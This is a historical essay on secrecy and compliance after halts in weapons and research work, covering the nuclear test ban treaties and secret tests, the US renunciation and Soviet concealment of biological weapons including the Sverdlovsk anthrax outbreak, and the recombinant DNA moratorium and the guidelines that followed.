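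The moratorium had no inspections and no penalty for leaving it, so a government could prepare to test while appearing to comply. The United States resumed underground tests in Nevada two weeks after the Soviet Union restarted, but did not begin its next large atmospheric series until April 1962. The two countries carried out 177 tests that year, more than in any other. Strontium-90 in St. Louis milk reached its highest monthly average, 38 picocuries per gram of calcium, in June 1963.

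### The treaty of 1963

On 5 August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It left out underground tests mainly because the parties could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet government feared spying and would accept only a few visits a year.

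| | Atmosphere, water or space | Underground, to the end of 1963 | Underground, from 1964 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 134 | 705 | 1,054 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 494 | 715 |

The American figures come from the U.S. Department of Energy and include 28 joint tests with Britain. The Soviet figures come from the official list that Russian ministries published in 1996. Each country carried out about two-thirds of its tests after 1963, all of them underground.

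The treaty's main achievement was cleaner air. In St. Louis, strontium-90 in milk fell from an average of 20 picocuries per gram of calcium in early 1964 to about 9 in 1967. The level then barely changed, which Rosenthal took as a sign that fresh strontium was still arriving. France and China, which had not signed the treaty, were still testing in the atmosphere.

Weapons development continued much as before. Boyer points out that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The official totals are 232 for 1964–1968 and 155 for 1959–1963. The comparison is slightly unfair because the earlier period includes most of the moratorium, but the United States conducted only 151 tests in the five years before the moratorium. Engineers also developed missiles that could carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Bernard Feld, an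 arms-control specialist, concluded in 1975 that the treaty might have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster".

### How the public lost interest

In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16% did. Boyer also found that magazines printed far fewer articles about nuclear weapons after 1963. The Student Peace Union had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but it attracted only 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. SANE, the most important American group against testing, dropped the word "nuclear" from its name in 1969.

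Boyer was not satisfied with two common explanations for the sudden fall in concern after 1963. One was "psychic numbing", the idea that people deaden their feelings about a threat too terrible to face, and the other was the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors. Both were present throughout the nuclear age, so neither can explain why concern fell so suddenly at that point.

He proposed several causes that did change. The treaties and better relations with Moscow made war seem less likely, and without mushroom clouds or fallout in the news, the weapons seemed unreal. Officials promoted peaceful nuclear power. Strategy had become a subject for specialists, who reassured the public that each side's ability to destroy the other would prevent an attack. Finally, the press and the peace movement turned their attention to the Vietnam War. In a 1969 poll, 63% named Vietnam as one of the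 country's main problems, while 2% named nuclear war.

Boyer has good evidence for the timing but cannot separate these causes, because most of them arose within two or three years of each other. The treaty is also only part of the explanation, since the Cuban missile crisis had ended peacefully less than a year earlier. But his account suggests how work can become less visible without anyone hiding it. Newspapers still reported underground tests, and the Senate argued over missile defences, though few people were paying attention.

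### Unannounced tests

An underground nuclear explosion sends out seismic waves that instruments in other countries can record, so foreign seismologists may easily detect a test even though it is hidden from view. The United States also announced most of its own tests.

The United States didn't announce all of its nuclear tests. In *Openness*, a December 1993 speech, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary disclosed 204 secret tests, about a fifth of the total. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Energy Dept. releases formerly secret records* (1993), they took place between 1963 and 1990, and 36 accidentally released radioactive particles into the atmosphere, apparently without lasting damage.

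The existence of such tests was already known. In May 1993, the department had acknowledged in *Announced United States Nuclear Tests* that it had left some underground tests off its public list. By the start of 1988, private researchers had used seismic records and other clues to identify 137 secret American tests, about two-thirds of the number O'Leary later disclosed. Most secret tests were small, which made them harder to find.

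O'Leary said the tests had been kept secret to stop the Russians from learning of them and monitoring them. This was the department's own explanation, and officials may also have welcomed the lack of publicity. But she gave it while criticising the department's past secrecy, when she had little reason to protect the department, and it fits the wider pattern of classification since 1946.

The treaty made it easier to keep tests secret, because an explosion in the open air produces a flash and a radioactive cloud, whereas a small one deep underground may produce only a faint tremor. Public alarm had helped cause the move underground, and the move let officials hide some tests, though the reason they gave for hiding them was rivalry with the Soviet Union.

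### What alarm brought into the open

Information about fallout mostly became more public. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, began Project Sunshine, a secret worldwide study of strontium-90. In February 1955, after a year of public questions about Bravo, it published an account of how far the bomb's fallout had spread. A congressional committee held public hearings on fallout in 1957, where scientists disagreed openly about the risks. By the time Rosenthal compared strontium-90 in teeth and milk, the milk figures were readily available for past and current years.

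The tooth survey produced data that the Commission did not control, even though another federal agency paid for the laboratory. The physician Eric Reiss presented its results to the Senate in support of the 1963 treaty. Officials might have released some of this information eventually, but the order of events suggests that public alarm forced them to release it sooner. They disclosed much less about the weapons themselves. Alarm was most effective at getting officials to release facts that citizens could partly discover on their own.

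### The 1996 treaty and the accusation against China

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, including those underground. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and it has not entered into force. The organisation set up to verify it already runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, but it cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect.

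The last American test was in 1992 and China's last official one was in 1996. In February 2026, American officials accused China of a secret test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan about 720 kilometres away had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor that was almost certainly an explosion. China denied the accusation and called it a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

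The monitoring organisation confirmed two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but said that these data alone could not establish the cause. The Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that its network can detect explosions of 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and both events were far below that level. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian group that monitors nuclear tests, told NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the pattern of waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so he could not rule out a natural event. Satellite images also show construction at Lop Nur, but this is weak evidence of a banned test because countries can use such sites for experiments that the treaty allows, as the United States does in Nevada.

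American officials say that China used decoupling, which means exploding the device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy passes into the rock as seismic waves. The United States showed that this can work in 1966, when it set off a 380-ton nuclear explosion in Mississippi in a cavity left by an earlier test. The seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid rock, like that of a blast of roughly 5 tons. Decoupling could therefore explain why the 2020 signal was so small, but a small signal is not evidence of decoupling, since a minor earthquake would also produce one.

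On 30 September 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the experiment as an imitation of a decoupled test. The experiment may help analysts interpret the next faint signal, but they still have very little data from 2020.

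## Biological weapons, 1968–1992: American renunciation and Soviet concealment

Biological weapons spread germs to kill or sicken people, animals or crops. Monitoring stations can detect most nuclear explosions from thousands of kilometres away, but a laboratory that grows bacteria for weapons sends out no such signal and may look from the street like one that makes vaccines. The governments that developed biological weapons in the twentieth century could usually rely on outsiders knowing very little about their work.

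President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, after more than a year of public anger over accidents with chemical weapons. Around the same time, the Soviet government secretly decided to expand its own programme enormously. In 1972 it signed a treaty banning biological weapons, which it then violated for about twenty years. Because the Soviet programme was already four decades old and had never been halted, its secret growth only appears to fit the claim.

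### The accidents of 1968 and 1969

Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan traced the American decision in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009). The public controversy grew out of a test in March 1968, when a military jet sprayed nerve agent, a chemical weapon, over the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Some of it drifted into a valley beyond the test site and killed or injured more than 6,000 sheep. The Army at first denied responsibility but later paid compensation.

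In February 1969 the television network NBC broadcast a documentary on chemical and biological weapons. Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York State, saw it and began questioning the Army. That spring, Americans learned that the Army had been quietly loading old chemical weapons onto ships and sinking them in the Atlantic. It planned to send another 27,000 tons across the country by train and sink those too.

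In July, nerve agent leaked at an American depot on Okinawa, a Japanese island then under American rule, and exposed 24 people. They all survived, but the leak revealed that the United States was secretly storing chemical weapons on the island. The news caused outrage in Japan.

The protests, press coverage and hearings in Congress clearly showed public alarm, but it was about chemical weapons. Dugway, the sea dumping and Okinawa did not involve biological weapons. Politicians and journalists usually discussed the two together, though, so anger about chemical weapons also brought attention to biological ones.

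### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defence, asked for a policy review in the spring of 1969. The memorandum ordering it is dated 28 May, according to the Meselson CBW Archive's document list, *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist whose papers the archive holds, was one of several scientists urging the government to give up biological weapons.

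The officials who carried out the review had practical doubts about biological weapons. Germs take days to make anyone ill, so they cannot stop an attack already under way. Their effects depend on the weather, and a contagious disease might spread back to the country that used it. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that he would respond to a biological attack with nuclear bombs. Advisers also worried that American research might show poorer countries how to get a weapon of mass destruction, since biological weapons are cheap compared with nuclear ones.

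The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep some biological weapons capability. But these weapons had never had much of a place in the services' war plans, and the programme had few powerful defenders.

On 25 November 1969, Nixon renounced biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate. He ordered the stockpile destroyed and limited future research to defence. Tucker's book review *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the programme had finally come to fruition after 25 years. So the low opinion of these weapons did not mean they had failed technically. Nixon's advisers thought they might well work, but doubted that the country would ever want to use them.

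Nixon's decisions on chemical weapons roughly indicate how much public anger contributed. Chemical weapons had caused all the accidents, so if the anger had decided the matter, they should have gone first. Nixon kept them and gave up biological weapons, which his advisers thought he could spare. On chemical weapons, he promised only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating agents, and he exempted the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam.

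Public alarm probably explains the timing of the review better than its outcome. Without the sheep deaths and the sea dumping, Laird would have had less reason to ask for a review that year, and a programme with few supporters might have continued for a long time because nobody was examining it. Nixon could also expect the announcement to earn him some goodwill during the huge protests against the Vietnam War.

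### The toxin gap

Nixon had not decided what to do about toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. Toxins cannot multiply or spread from person to person, so officials could class them as chemical weapons. But the Army worked on them in its biological laboratories, and a factory that could make toxins might also be able to grow germs.

Tucker and Mahan describe how scientists at Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons laboratory in Maryland, took advantage of the uncertainty by rewriting their research proposals to concern toxins rather than germs. Outside critics had noticed the same gap, and a paper titled *What Policy for Toxins?* was circulating privately in January 1970. Nixon extended the ban to toxins in February.

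The scientists were relabelling their work rather than hiding it, and they had less than three months to do it. Still, they soon found a gap in the rule. Nixon could close it quickly because people inside and outside the government already knew about it.

A small breach went undetected for much longer, until a Senate committee led by Frank Church revealed in 1975 that a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) official had kept about 11 grams of a toxin in a laboratory vault, in defiance of Nixon's order. This fully counts as concealment after a halt, but the official had kept an existing stock, and the committee did not uncover a secret programme to make more.

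The main programme did stop. The government destroyed its weapons over the next three years in front of American and foreign journalists, and began turning part of Fort Detrick into cancer laboratories. Defensive research continued, some of it classified, and outsiders can't always tell such work from preparations for attack.

### A Soviet programme in decline

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the start of the Soviet programme to a secret decree of 1928. It relies heavily on interviews that Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg conducted with former Soviet weapons scientists for a book published in 2012. The scientists knew their own laboratories well but lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made decisions. The documents that would settle the matter remain closed, so much of what follows about motives is informed reconstruction.

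By the late 1960s the Soviet programme was doing badly, and some senior officers wanted to close it. Nuclear weapons seemed to make it unnecessary. Soviet biology was also far behind that of the West. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin and his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, to suppress genetics in favour of his own false theories, and the field began to recover only after Khrushchev fell in 1964.

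Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted and politically ambitious chemist, was largely responsible for reviving the programme. He became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, at about 36, and was soon one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the country's highest political body. He saw that Western biologists were learning to manipulate genes, and he wanted money to catch up.

According to Vladimir Pasechnik, a laboratory director who later defected, Ovchinnikov sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 arguing that the country needed modern biology to develop weapons. Pasechnik never read the memorandum but heard about it from friends in the Academy. In another story, Ovchinnikov explained that the Central Committee would give nothing for ten new medicines but would fully support one new weapon. Zilinskas acknowledges that Ovchinnikov may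 never have said this. But several of the scientists believed that he had no interest in weapons research for its own sake and used it to gain power and direct money to the scientists he favoured.

He found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who had run the programme since the 1950s and believed in it. The General Staff, which planned Soviet forces, had its own reasons to listen. Its officers thought the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons, and Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the border in 1969. Enemies could not prepare for a weapon they did not know about, so it might make up for some of these disadvantages.

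Zilinskas places the Soviet decision to expand the program between 1969 and 1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, written testimony for the US Congress, says that the Central Committee approved the expansion at the end of 1971. American biologists did not call for a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments until 1974, so that moratorium cannot have caused the decision.

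### Did the American halt encourage the Soviet expansion?

Nixon's decision does fall within the right period, and Zilinskas suggests it may at first have helped the Soviet officers who wanted to close the programme, since the Americans had concluded that such weapons "lacked military usefulness". Smirnov had to counter this argument, and the obvious way was to say that the Americans were lying.

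Many Soviet officials seem to have believed that the American programme continued, or at least to have found the belief convenient. They supposed that Nixon had moved the work into universities and private companies. Boris Petrovsky, the Soviet health minister, toured former American weapons buildings in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. All the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed remembered compulsory briefings at which the KGB told them that the American programme was still running.

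Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known better. But military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to help generals get money, and politicians had no independent way to correct it. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, disliked thinking about military questions and mostly left them to the Ministry of Defence.

American agencies helped sustain the distrust. From 1965, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the US Army fed false information about chemical and biological weapons to Soviet intelligence, hoping to mislead Soviet scientists. Leitenberg says that after November 1969 they used a double agent to claim that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

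Whether the messages had any effect is disputed, and Leitenberg's own conclusions have differed. In their 2012 book, he and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book. In his 2014 testimony, Leitenberg concluded that the operation had not affected the Soviet decision. He had interviewed senior weapons scientists and former officials from the Politburo staff and the foreign ministry, and he had Central Committee papers that never mentioned the American messages.

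Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so what they omit is weak evidence of what anyone believed in 1970. The interviews are better evidence, though officials who served under Mikhail Gorbachev in the late 1980s may have known little about how an earlier generation reached its decision. The false messages could have had some influence, because they were arriving in the same months that Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were making their case.

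But the two men had other arguments. In 1967, while the American programme still existed, the Soviet leadership had already ordered preparations to match it. At most, the messages probably gave Smirnov more evidence for something he wanted his colleagues to believe. If the messages did make a difference, the harm came from American officials pretending to have a secret programme after closing the real one.

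The Soviet programme would probably also have been no smaller if Nixon had kept the American one. Smirnov had to claim that the Americans were still making biological weapons, and he would have found it easier to persuade his colleagues if that had been true.

### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons in 1969. Before then, negotiators had usually dealt with biological and chemical weapons together, and the Soviet Union opposed separating them until 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons.

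The convention has no verification system. Leitenberg says the British draft included on-site checks, which American and Soviet negotiators removed, while Tucker and Mahan say it did not. The draft did let the United Nations investigate an alleged attack, which may explain the disagreement. In the final version, a country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

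Inspection would have been difficult in any case, because a factory for vaccines or animal feed uses much of the same equipment as one for biological weapons. The American government had already given up its biological weapons without asking for anything in return, so it may have felt it had little to lose from a weak treaty.

The Soviet government took advantage of the similarity between civilian and military biology. A top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to be part of the civilian biotechnology industry but reported to a military directorate. Its institutes could hire scientists and buy equipment as if they were developing medicines. A second edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave civilian institutes their own reasons to grow. Leitenberg puts the whole programme, including the facilities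 of three ministries, at 40 to 50 sites for research, development and production.

The 1972 convention made the Soviet programme more secret. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov publicly declared that the Soviet Union was fully prepared to use bacteriological weapons against anyone who used them first. His colleagues thought this a serious indiscretion, but it broke no agreement. After 1972, Soviet leaders could no longer admit to having the weapons, even as a deterrent. Zilinskas says the programme was more highly classified than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal.

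This episode fits the claim best, since the Soviet authorities hid the work more carefully because a treaty banned it. But the ban's effect on secrecy was probably modest. The programme had been secret since 1928, and Soviet generals would have wanted to hide it even without a treaty, because part of its appeal was that it would take an enemy by surprise.

More openness about American research might not have helped either. Several Soviet scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the post-war writings of one American weapons scientist were the main reason their government had strengthened its programme in the 1950s. Later, Soviet engineers apparently used technical reports that American officials had carelessly declassified. Being open about the end of a programme helps build trust, but it does not require publishing how the weapons worked.

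### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the south of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax, a bacterial disease that mainly affects grazing animals. People can catch it from infected meat or hides, or by breathing in its spores, which is the deadliest route. At least 66 people died.

Soviet officials said that the victims had eaten contaminated meat. The US government publicly asked about the outbreak in March 1980 and suspected an accident at Compound 19, a military site in the city. The Soviet account had some basis, because anthrax was known among livestock in the region and the sale of contaminated meat had caused outbreaks before. In 1988, when only the Soviet side had detailed evidence, Soviet doctors presented the account in the United States, and several American scientists, including Meselson, found it plausible.

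Meselson got permission to investigate after the Soviet Union collapsed. He went to the city with a team in 1992, and some of them returned in 1993. The KGB had taken the hospital records, so the researchers traced the victims through an official list of those who had died, dates on gravestones, and interviews with surviving patients and victims' families. They mainly wanted to find out where each person had been during the day in early April 1979.

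*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson and colleagues, 1994) mapped the victims' locations, most of which fell in a narrow strip running about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Farther out, sheep and cattle had died in villages along the same line. Weather records from the local airport showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. Contaminated meat would not have produced this pattern, since people carry meat home in every direction.

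Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, provided independent medical evidence. They had kept tissue samples and notes from 42 autopsies despite the KGB's efforts to collect all such material. The damage was mainly in the chest, which meant the victims had inhaled the spores.

The research established where the spores came from but revealed less about how they got out. Ken Alibek, a former senior official of Biopreparat, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody replaced it before the next shift began. He was not there and had heard the story from colleagues.

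Sverdlovsk is good evidence that secrecy made the work more dangerous. By most accounts, the military did not tell local doctors what had escaped, so the doctors lost time working out what they were treating. Health workers later handed out antibiotics and vaccinated people, but residents did not know they might have breathed in the spores. The authorities also could not discuss the cause openly, as they might have after a chemical plant explosion. Zilinskas says the authorities closed the production plant and moved its work to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan.

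In an earlier accident, smallpox escaped from an open-air weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea and started an outbreak in the port of Aralsk. Zilinskas dates the outbreak to 1972 and counts five deaths, while other accounts put it in 1971 with three. On either date, the convention was not yet in force, and the programme had been taking such risks in secret for decades.

### Defections and a partial confession

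Even after Sverdlovsk, Western governments knew little about the programme as a whole. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judged American intelligence on it to be "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s and only a little better in the 1980s. Private researchers had detected underground nuclear tests from seismic records, but nobody outside the Soviet Union had a comparable way to count secret laboratories.

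In October 1989, Pasechnik defected to Britain and described Biopreparat to British and American officials. Between May 1990 and July 1991, the two governments raised the matter with Soviet leaders up to fifteen times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed. Politburo papers show that he knew about it, though Leitenberg adds that military officials habitually lied to him. The two governments complained privately. They were negotiating with Gorbachev about nuclear weapons and the future of Germany, and a public scandal could have weakened him.

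Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president after the Soviet Union dissolved, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak. In 1992, under American pressure, he admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the convention and that the programme had continued until March of that year. He told a Russian newspaper that the military had caused the anthrax deaths. He also promised to close the programme and dismiss those who had run it, but according to Leitenberg he did neither.

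After more people defected, the United States and Britain said in September 1992 that the work was still going on. Russia then agreed to let them visit its military biological laboratories, but talks about how to arrange the visits continued until 1996 and then stopped. Western specialists got much better access to Biopreparat's civilian institutes, where they could see what was happening because American and European governments were paying to convert the institutes to peaceful work.

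Under Vladimir Putin, who became acting president at the end of 1999, the government withdrew Yeltsin's admission. Its official position is that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. In a newspaper article in 2012, Putin listed "genetic" weapons among those that countries would develop in the more distant future. Zilinskas and Leitenberg both found this worrying, because it is hard to imagine a genetic weapon that the convention would allow.

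In its annual compliance report, the US State Department (2025) assessed, as it had in 2024, that Russia maintains an offensive programme in violation of the convention. The Washington Times (2025) summarised the finding more mildly, as concern about Russian research that may not comply with the convention. The public versions of the compliance reports contain little of the underlying evidence. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that Russia's three main military biological laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and he and Zilinskas had earlier conceded that the situation inside might be "better than might be feared".

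## Recombinant DNA, 1973–1982: a public pause and published rules

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked their colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They announced the request at a press conference and published it in scientific journals. The pause lasted about seven months and ended with published safety rules, which became the basis of federal guidelines in 1976.

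Scientists first halted the experiments when few people outside biology had heard of them. Public alarm led to a second halt about two years later, when the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned that Harvard might create a monster and the city council suspended the work there. Biologists seem to have hidden very little after either halt, although one laboratory kept quiet for months about breaking the rules, and most companies never had to follow them.

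### How to splice a gene

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, written A, C, G and T. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for one protein. In the early 1970s, biologists wanted to study single animal genes but could not get enough copies of one, so they put the gene into a bacterium and let the bacterium multiply.

Many bacteria carry plasmids, small rings of DNA that they copy along with their chromosomes. A researcher extracts a plasmid and opens it with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. The restriction enzyme EcoRI, which cuts at GAATTC, came from Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), in 1972. In a random string of DNA's four letters, any given six-letter sequence occurs about once every 4,096 (4⁶) letters, so EcoRI cuts a small plasmid or virus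 in only one or a few places.

EcoRI cuts the two strands of DNA at slightly different points and leaves a short single-stranded tail at each end. Time's *Doomsday*, a 1977 article, compared the cut to a carpenter's mortise joint. Any other DNA cut with EcoRI has matching tails, so a piece of toad DNA cut this way will stick to the ends of the opened plasmid. A second enzyme seals the joins, and the researcher mixes the enlarged plasmids with *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a common gut bacterium, and some of the bacteria take one up. If one of these bacteria divides every 20 minutes, it can have just over a billion (2³⁰) descendants after ten hours, and nearly all of them may carry the toad gene.

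Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had joined DNA from different organisms in 1972 by a much more laborious method. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford developed the simpler one in 1973. Berg said in Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) that it "made it possible for anybody to do anything".

Berg's plans had already caused the first argument about safety. His group wanted to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. In June 1971 his student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, was horrified that anyone would put tumour virus genes into a bacterium that lives in people, and telephoned Berg. Fredrickson (1991) adds in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Pollack objected to scientists doing the first, messiest experiments in secret and then announcing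 them at a press conference. Berg consulted other scientists, could not rule out a risk, and postponed that part of the work.

### The Berg letter

Boyer described the new method in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal meeting in New Hampshire. By one account, Cohen had made him promise to say nothing about their current work. But Boyer told the audience that he and Cohen had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics, and someone called out that they could now combine any DNA. Two researchers then asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to schedule a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, the remaining participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, asking it to look into the hazards. They also agreed to publish the letter, which *Science* printed that September.

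The Academy asked Berg to take charge, and he gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. He later recalled the biologist Norton Zinder saying that if they had any guts, they would tell people not to do these experiments. The group did so in *Science* on 26 July, in what became known as the Berg letter.

In the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to defer only two types of experiment, although people often describe it as a call to stop recombinant DNA research. Type 1 experiments would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have, or create plasmids with new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics. Type 2 experiments would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids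 or to other viral DNA.

Experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria could continue, but the group asked scientists to weigh them carefully because animal DNA often contains sequences resembling those of tumour viruses. The eleven signatories conceded that they were judging a potential rather than a demonstrated risk. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

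The moratorium came before widespread public alarm. Time reported that little news of the work had passed outside the field before the scientists acted, and that the few published reports were almost incomprehensible to laymen. Some people were uneasy about biology in general, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* mentions the influence of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly microbe. Nobody had yet forced the scientists to act, but they may have hoped to prevent a public reaction. An article in *Science* had warned that research could face restrictions if people began to doubt that scientists were acting responsibly.

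Time magazine compared the letter with the 1939 attempt by Leo Szilard and other physicists to stop publication of research on nuclear fission. Szilard wanted physicists to continue their experiments and withhold the results, whereas Berg's group stopped the experiments and explained why publicly.

### Did scientists obey?

No breach of the moratorium by the scientists the letter was written for seems to have come to light, and there are good reasons to think few occurred. The National Library of Medicine says scientists "universally observed" the moratorium, but nobody can know that, since there were no inspections and the Soviet Union's secret weapons scientists had no reason to take part.

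Fredrickson points out that biologists get credit by publishing first. Nobody could publish a deferred experiment without revealing that they had broken the pause. Berg also often knew what his colleagues were planning, because those who wanted to try the technique had been asking him for materials. Most people lost little by waiting, since the pause was narrow and would end with a meeting.

Some scientists did set aside work they cared about. David Baltimore, a virologist at MIT who had signed the letter, paused his polio studies. Irving Johnson, of the drug maker Eli Lilly, later wrote that Lilly had also halted its work until after the meeting. The company had an interest in looking responsible, but his account at least suggests that industry did not see the pause as a chance to get ahead.

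### Asilomar, February 1975

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 scientists attended, roughly 90 of them American. Berg chose the final participants, almost all of them leading molecular biologists. The organisers also invited sixteen journalists, on condition that they file nothing until the conference ended. Reporters could record the sessions for their own use but could not broadcast the tapes.

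The scientists found it hard to agree. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the Berg letter but now wanted to end the moratorium with or without rules, and complained that nobody could measure the risks. On the last evening, several lawyers explained that a laboratory head might be personally liable if an employee fell ill. Berg recalled that they "put the fear of God into the audience". The organisers worked through the night on recommendations that nearly everyone accepted the next day.

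*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended resuming most of the work with containment matched to the estimated risk. It described four levels of precaution, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with airlocks and showers. It also proposed biological barriers, meaning bacteria and plasmids that could not survive or spread outside the laboratory.

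Scientists could now do many of the experiments they had deferred in 1974, if they had suitable facilities. But the new rules were stricter for some work that the Berg letter had allowed. For example, anyone putting DNA from mammals or birds into bacteria now needed the second-highest level of containment and a weakened strain. The organisers advised against a few experiments for the time being, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

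### The NIH guidelines

The day after the Asilomar meeting, the NIH's advisory committee adopted interim rules based on the meeting's statement. The full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976 and gave each permitted experiment two ratings, one for the laboratory and one for the organism.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as avoiding airborne droplets |
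| P3 | The whole laboratory under negative air pressure, so that air flows inwards |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving, as for the most dangerous germs |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | A weakened strain, of which about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain that researchers had also tested by feeding it to animals |

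Each kind of barrier limited the harm if the other failed. Ten millilitres of a dense culture may contain ten billion bacteria. If someone spilled all of it down a drain, about 100 bacteria of an EK2 strain would survive (10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁸). Because some would survive, the more worrying experiments still needed a secure room.

The guidelines had weak legal force. Berger's 1978 law article, *Government Regulation of the Pursuit of Knowledge*, explains that they bound only researchers with NIH grants, and that the only penalty was loss of the grant. In theory, a company could ignore them completely. The NIH could not inspect laboratories widely, and it was awkwardly placed to police scientists whose work it sponsored.

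### The halt in Cambridge

Harvard had meanwhile applied to build a containment laboratory for genetic research. On 8 June 1976 the *Boston Phoenix*, a local newspaper, put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, called a public hearing.

The hearing took place on 23 June, the day the NIH issued its guidelines. Residents filled City Hall, high school students sang "This Land Is Your Land", and one official came dressed as the American flag. Vellucci asked in the press whether this was the answer to "Dr. Frankenstein's dream". The scientists who came to explain the guidelines left many councillors more confused, and the meeting lasted until one in the morning.

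In July the council voted for a three-month halt and later extended it by another three months. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* describes this as a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but Berger, citing testimony to Congress, says it covered only the two most hazardous classes of experiment that the NIH allowed. Less hazardous work could therefore continue legally in the same buildings.

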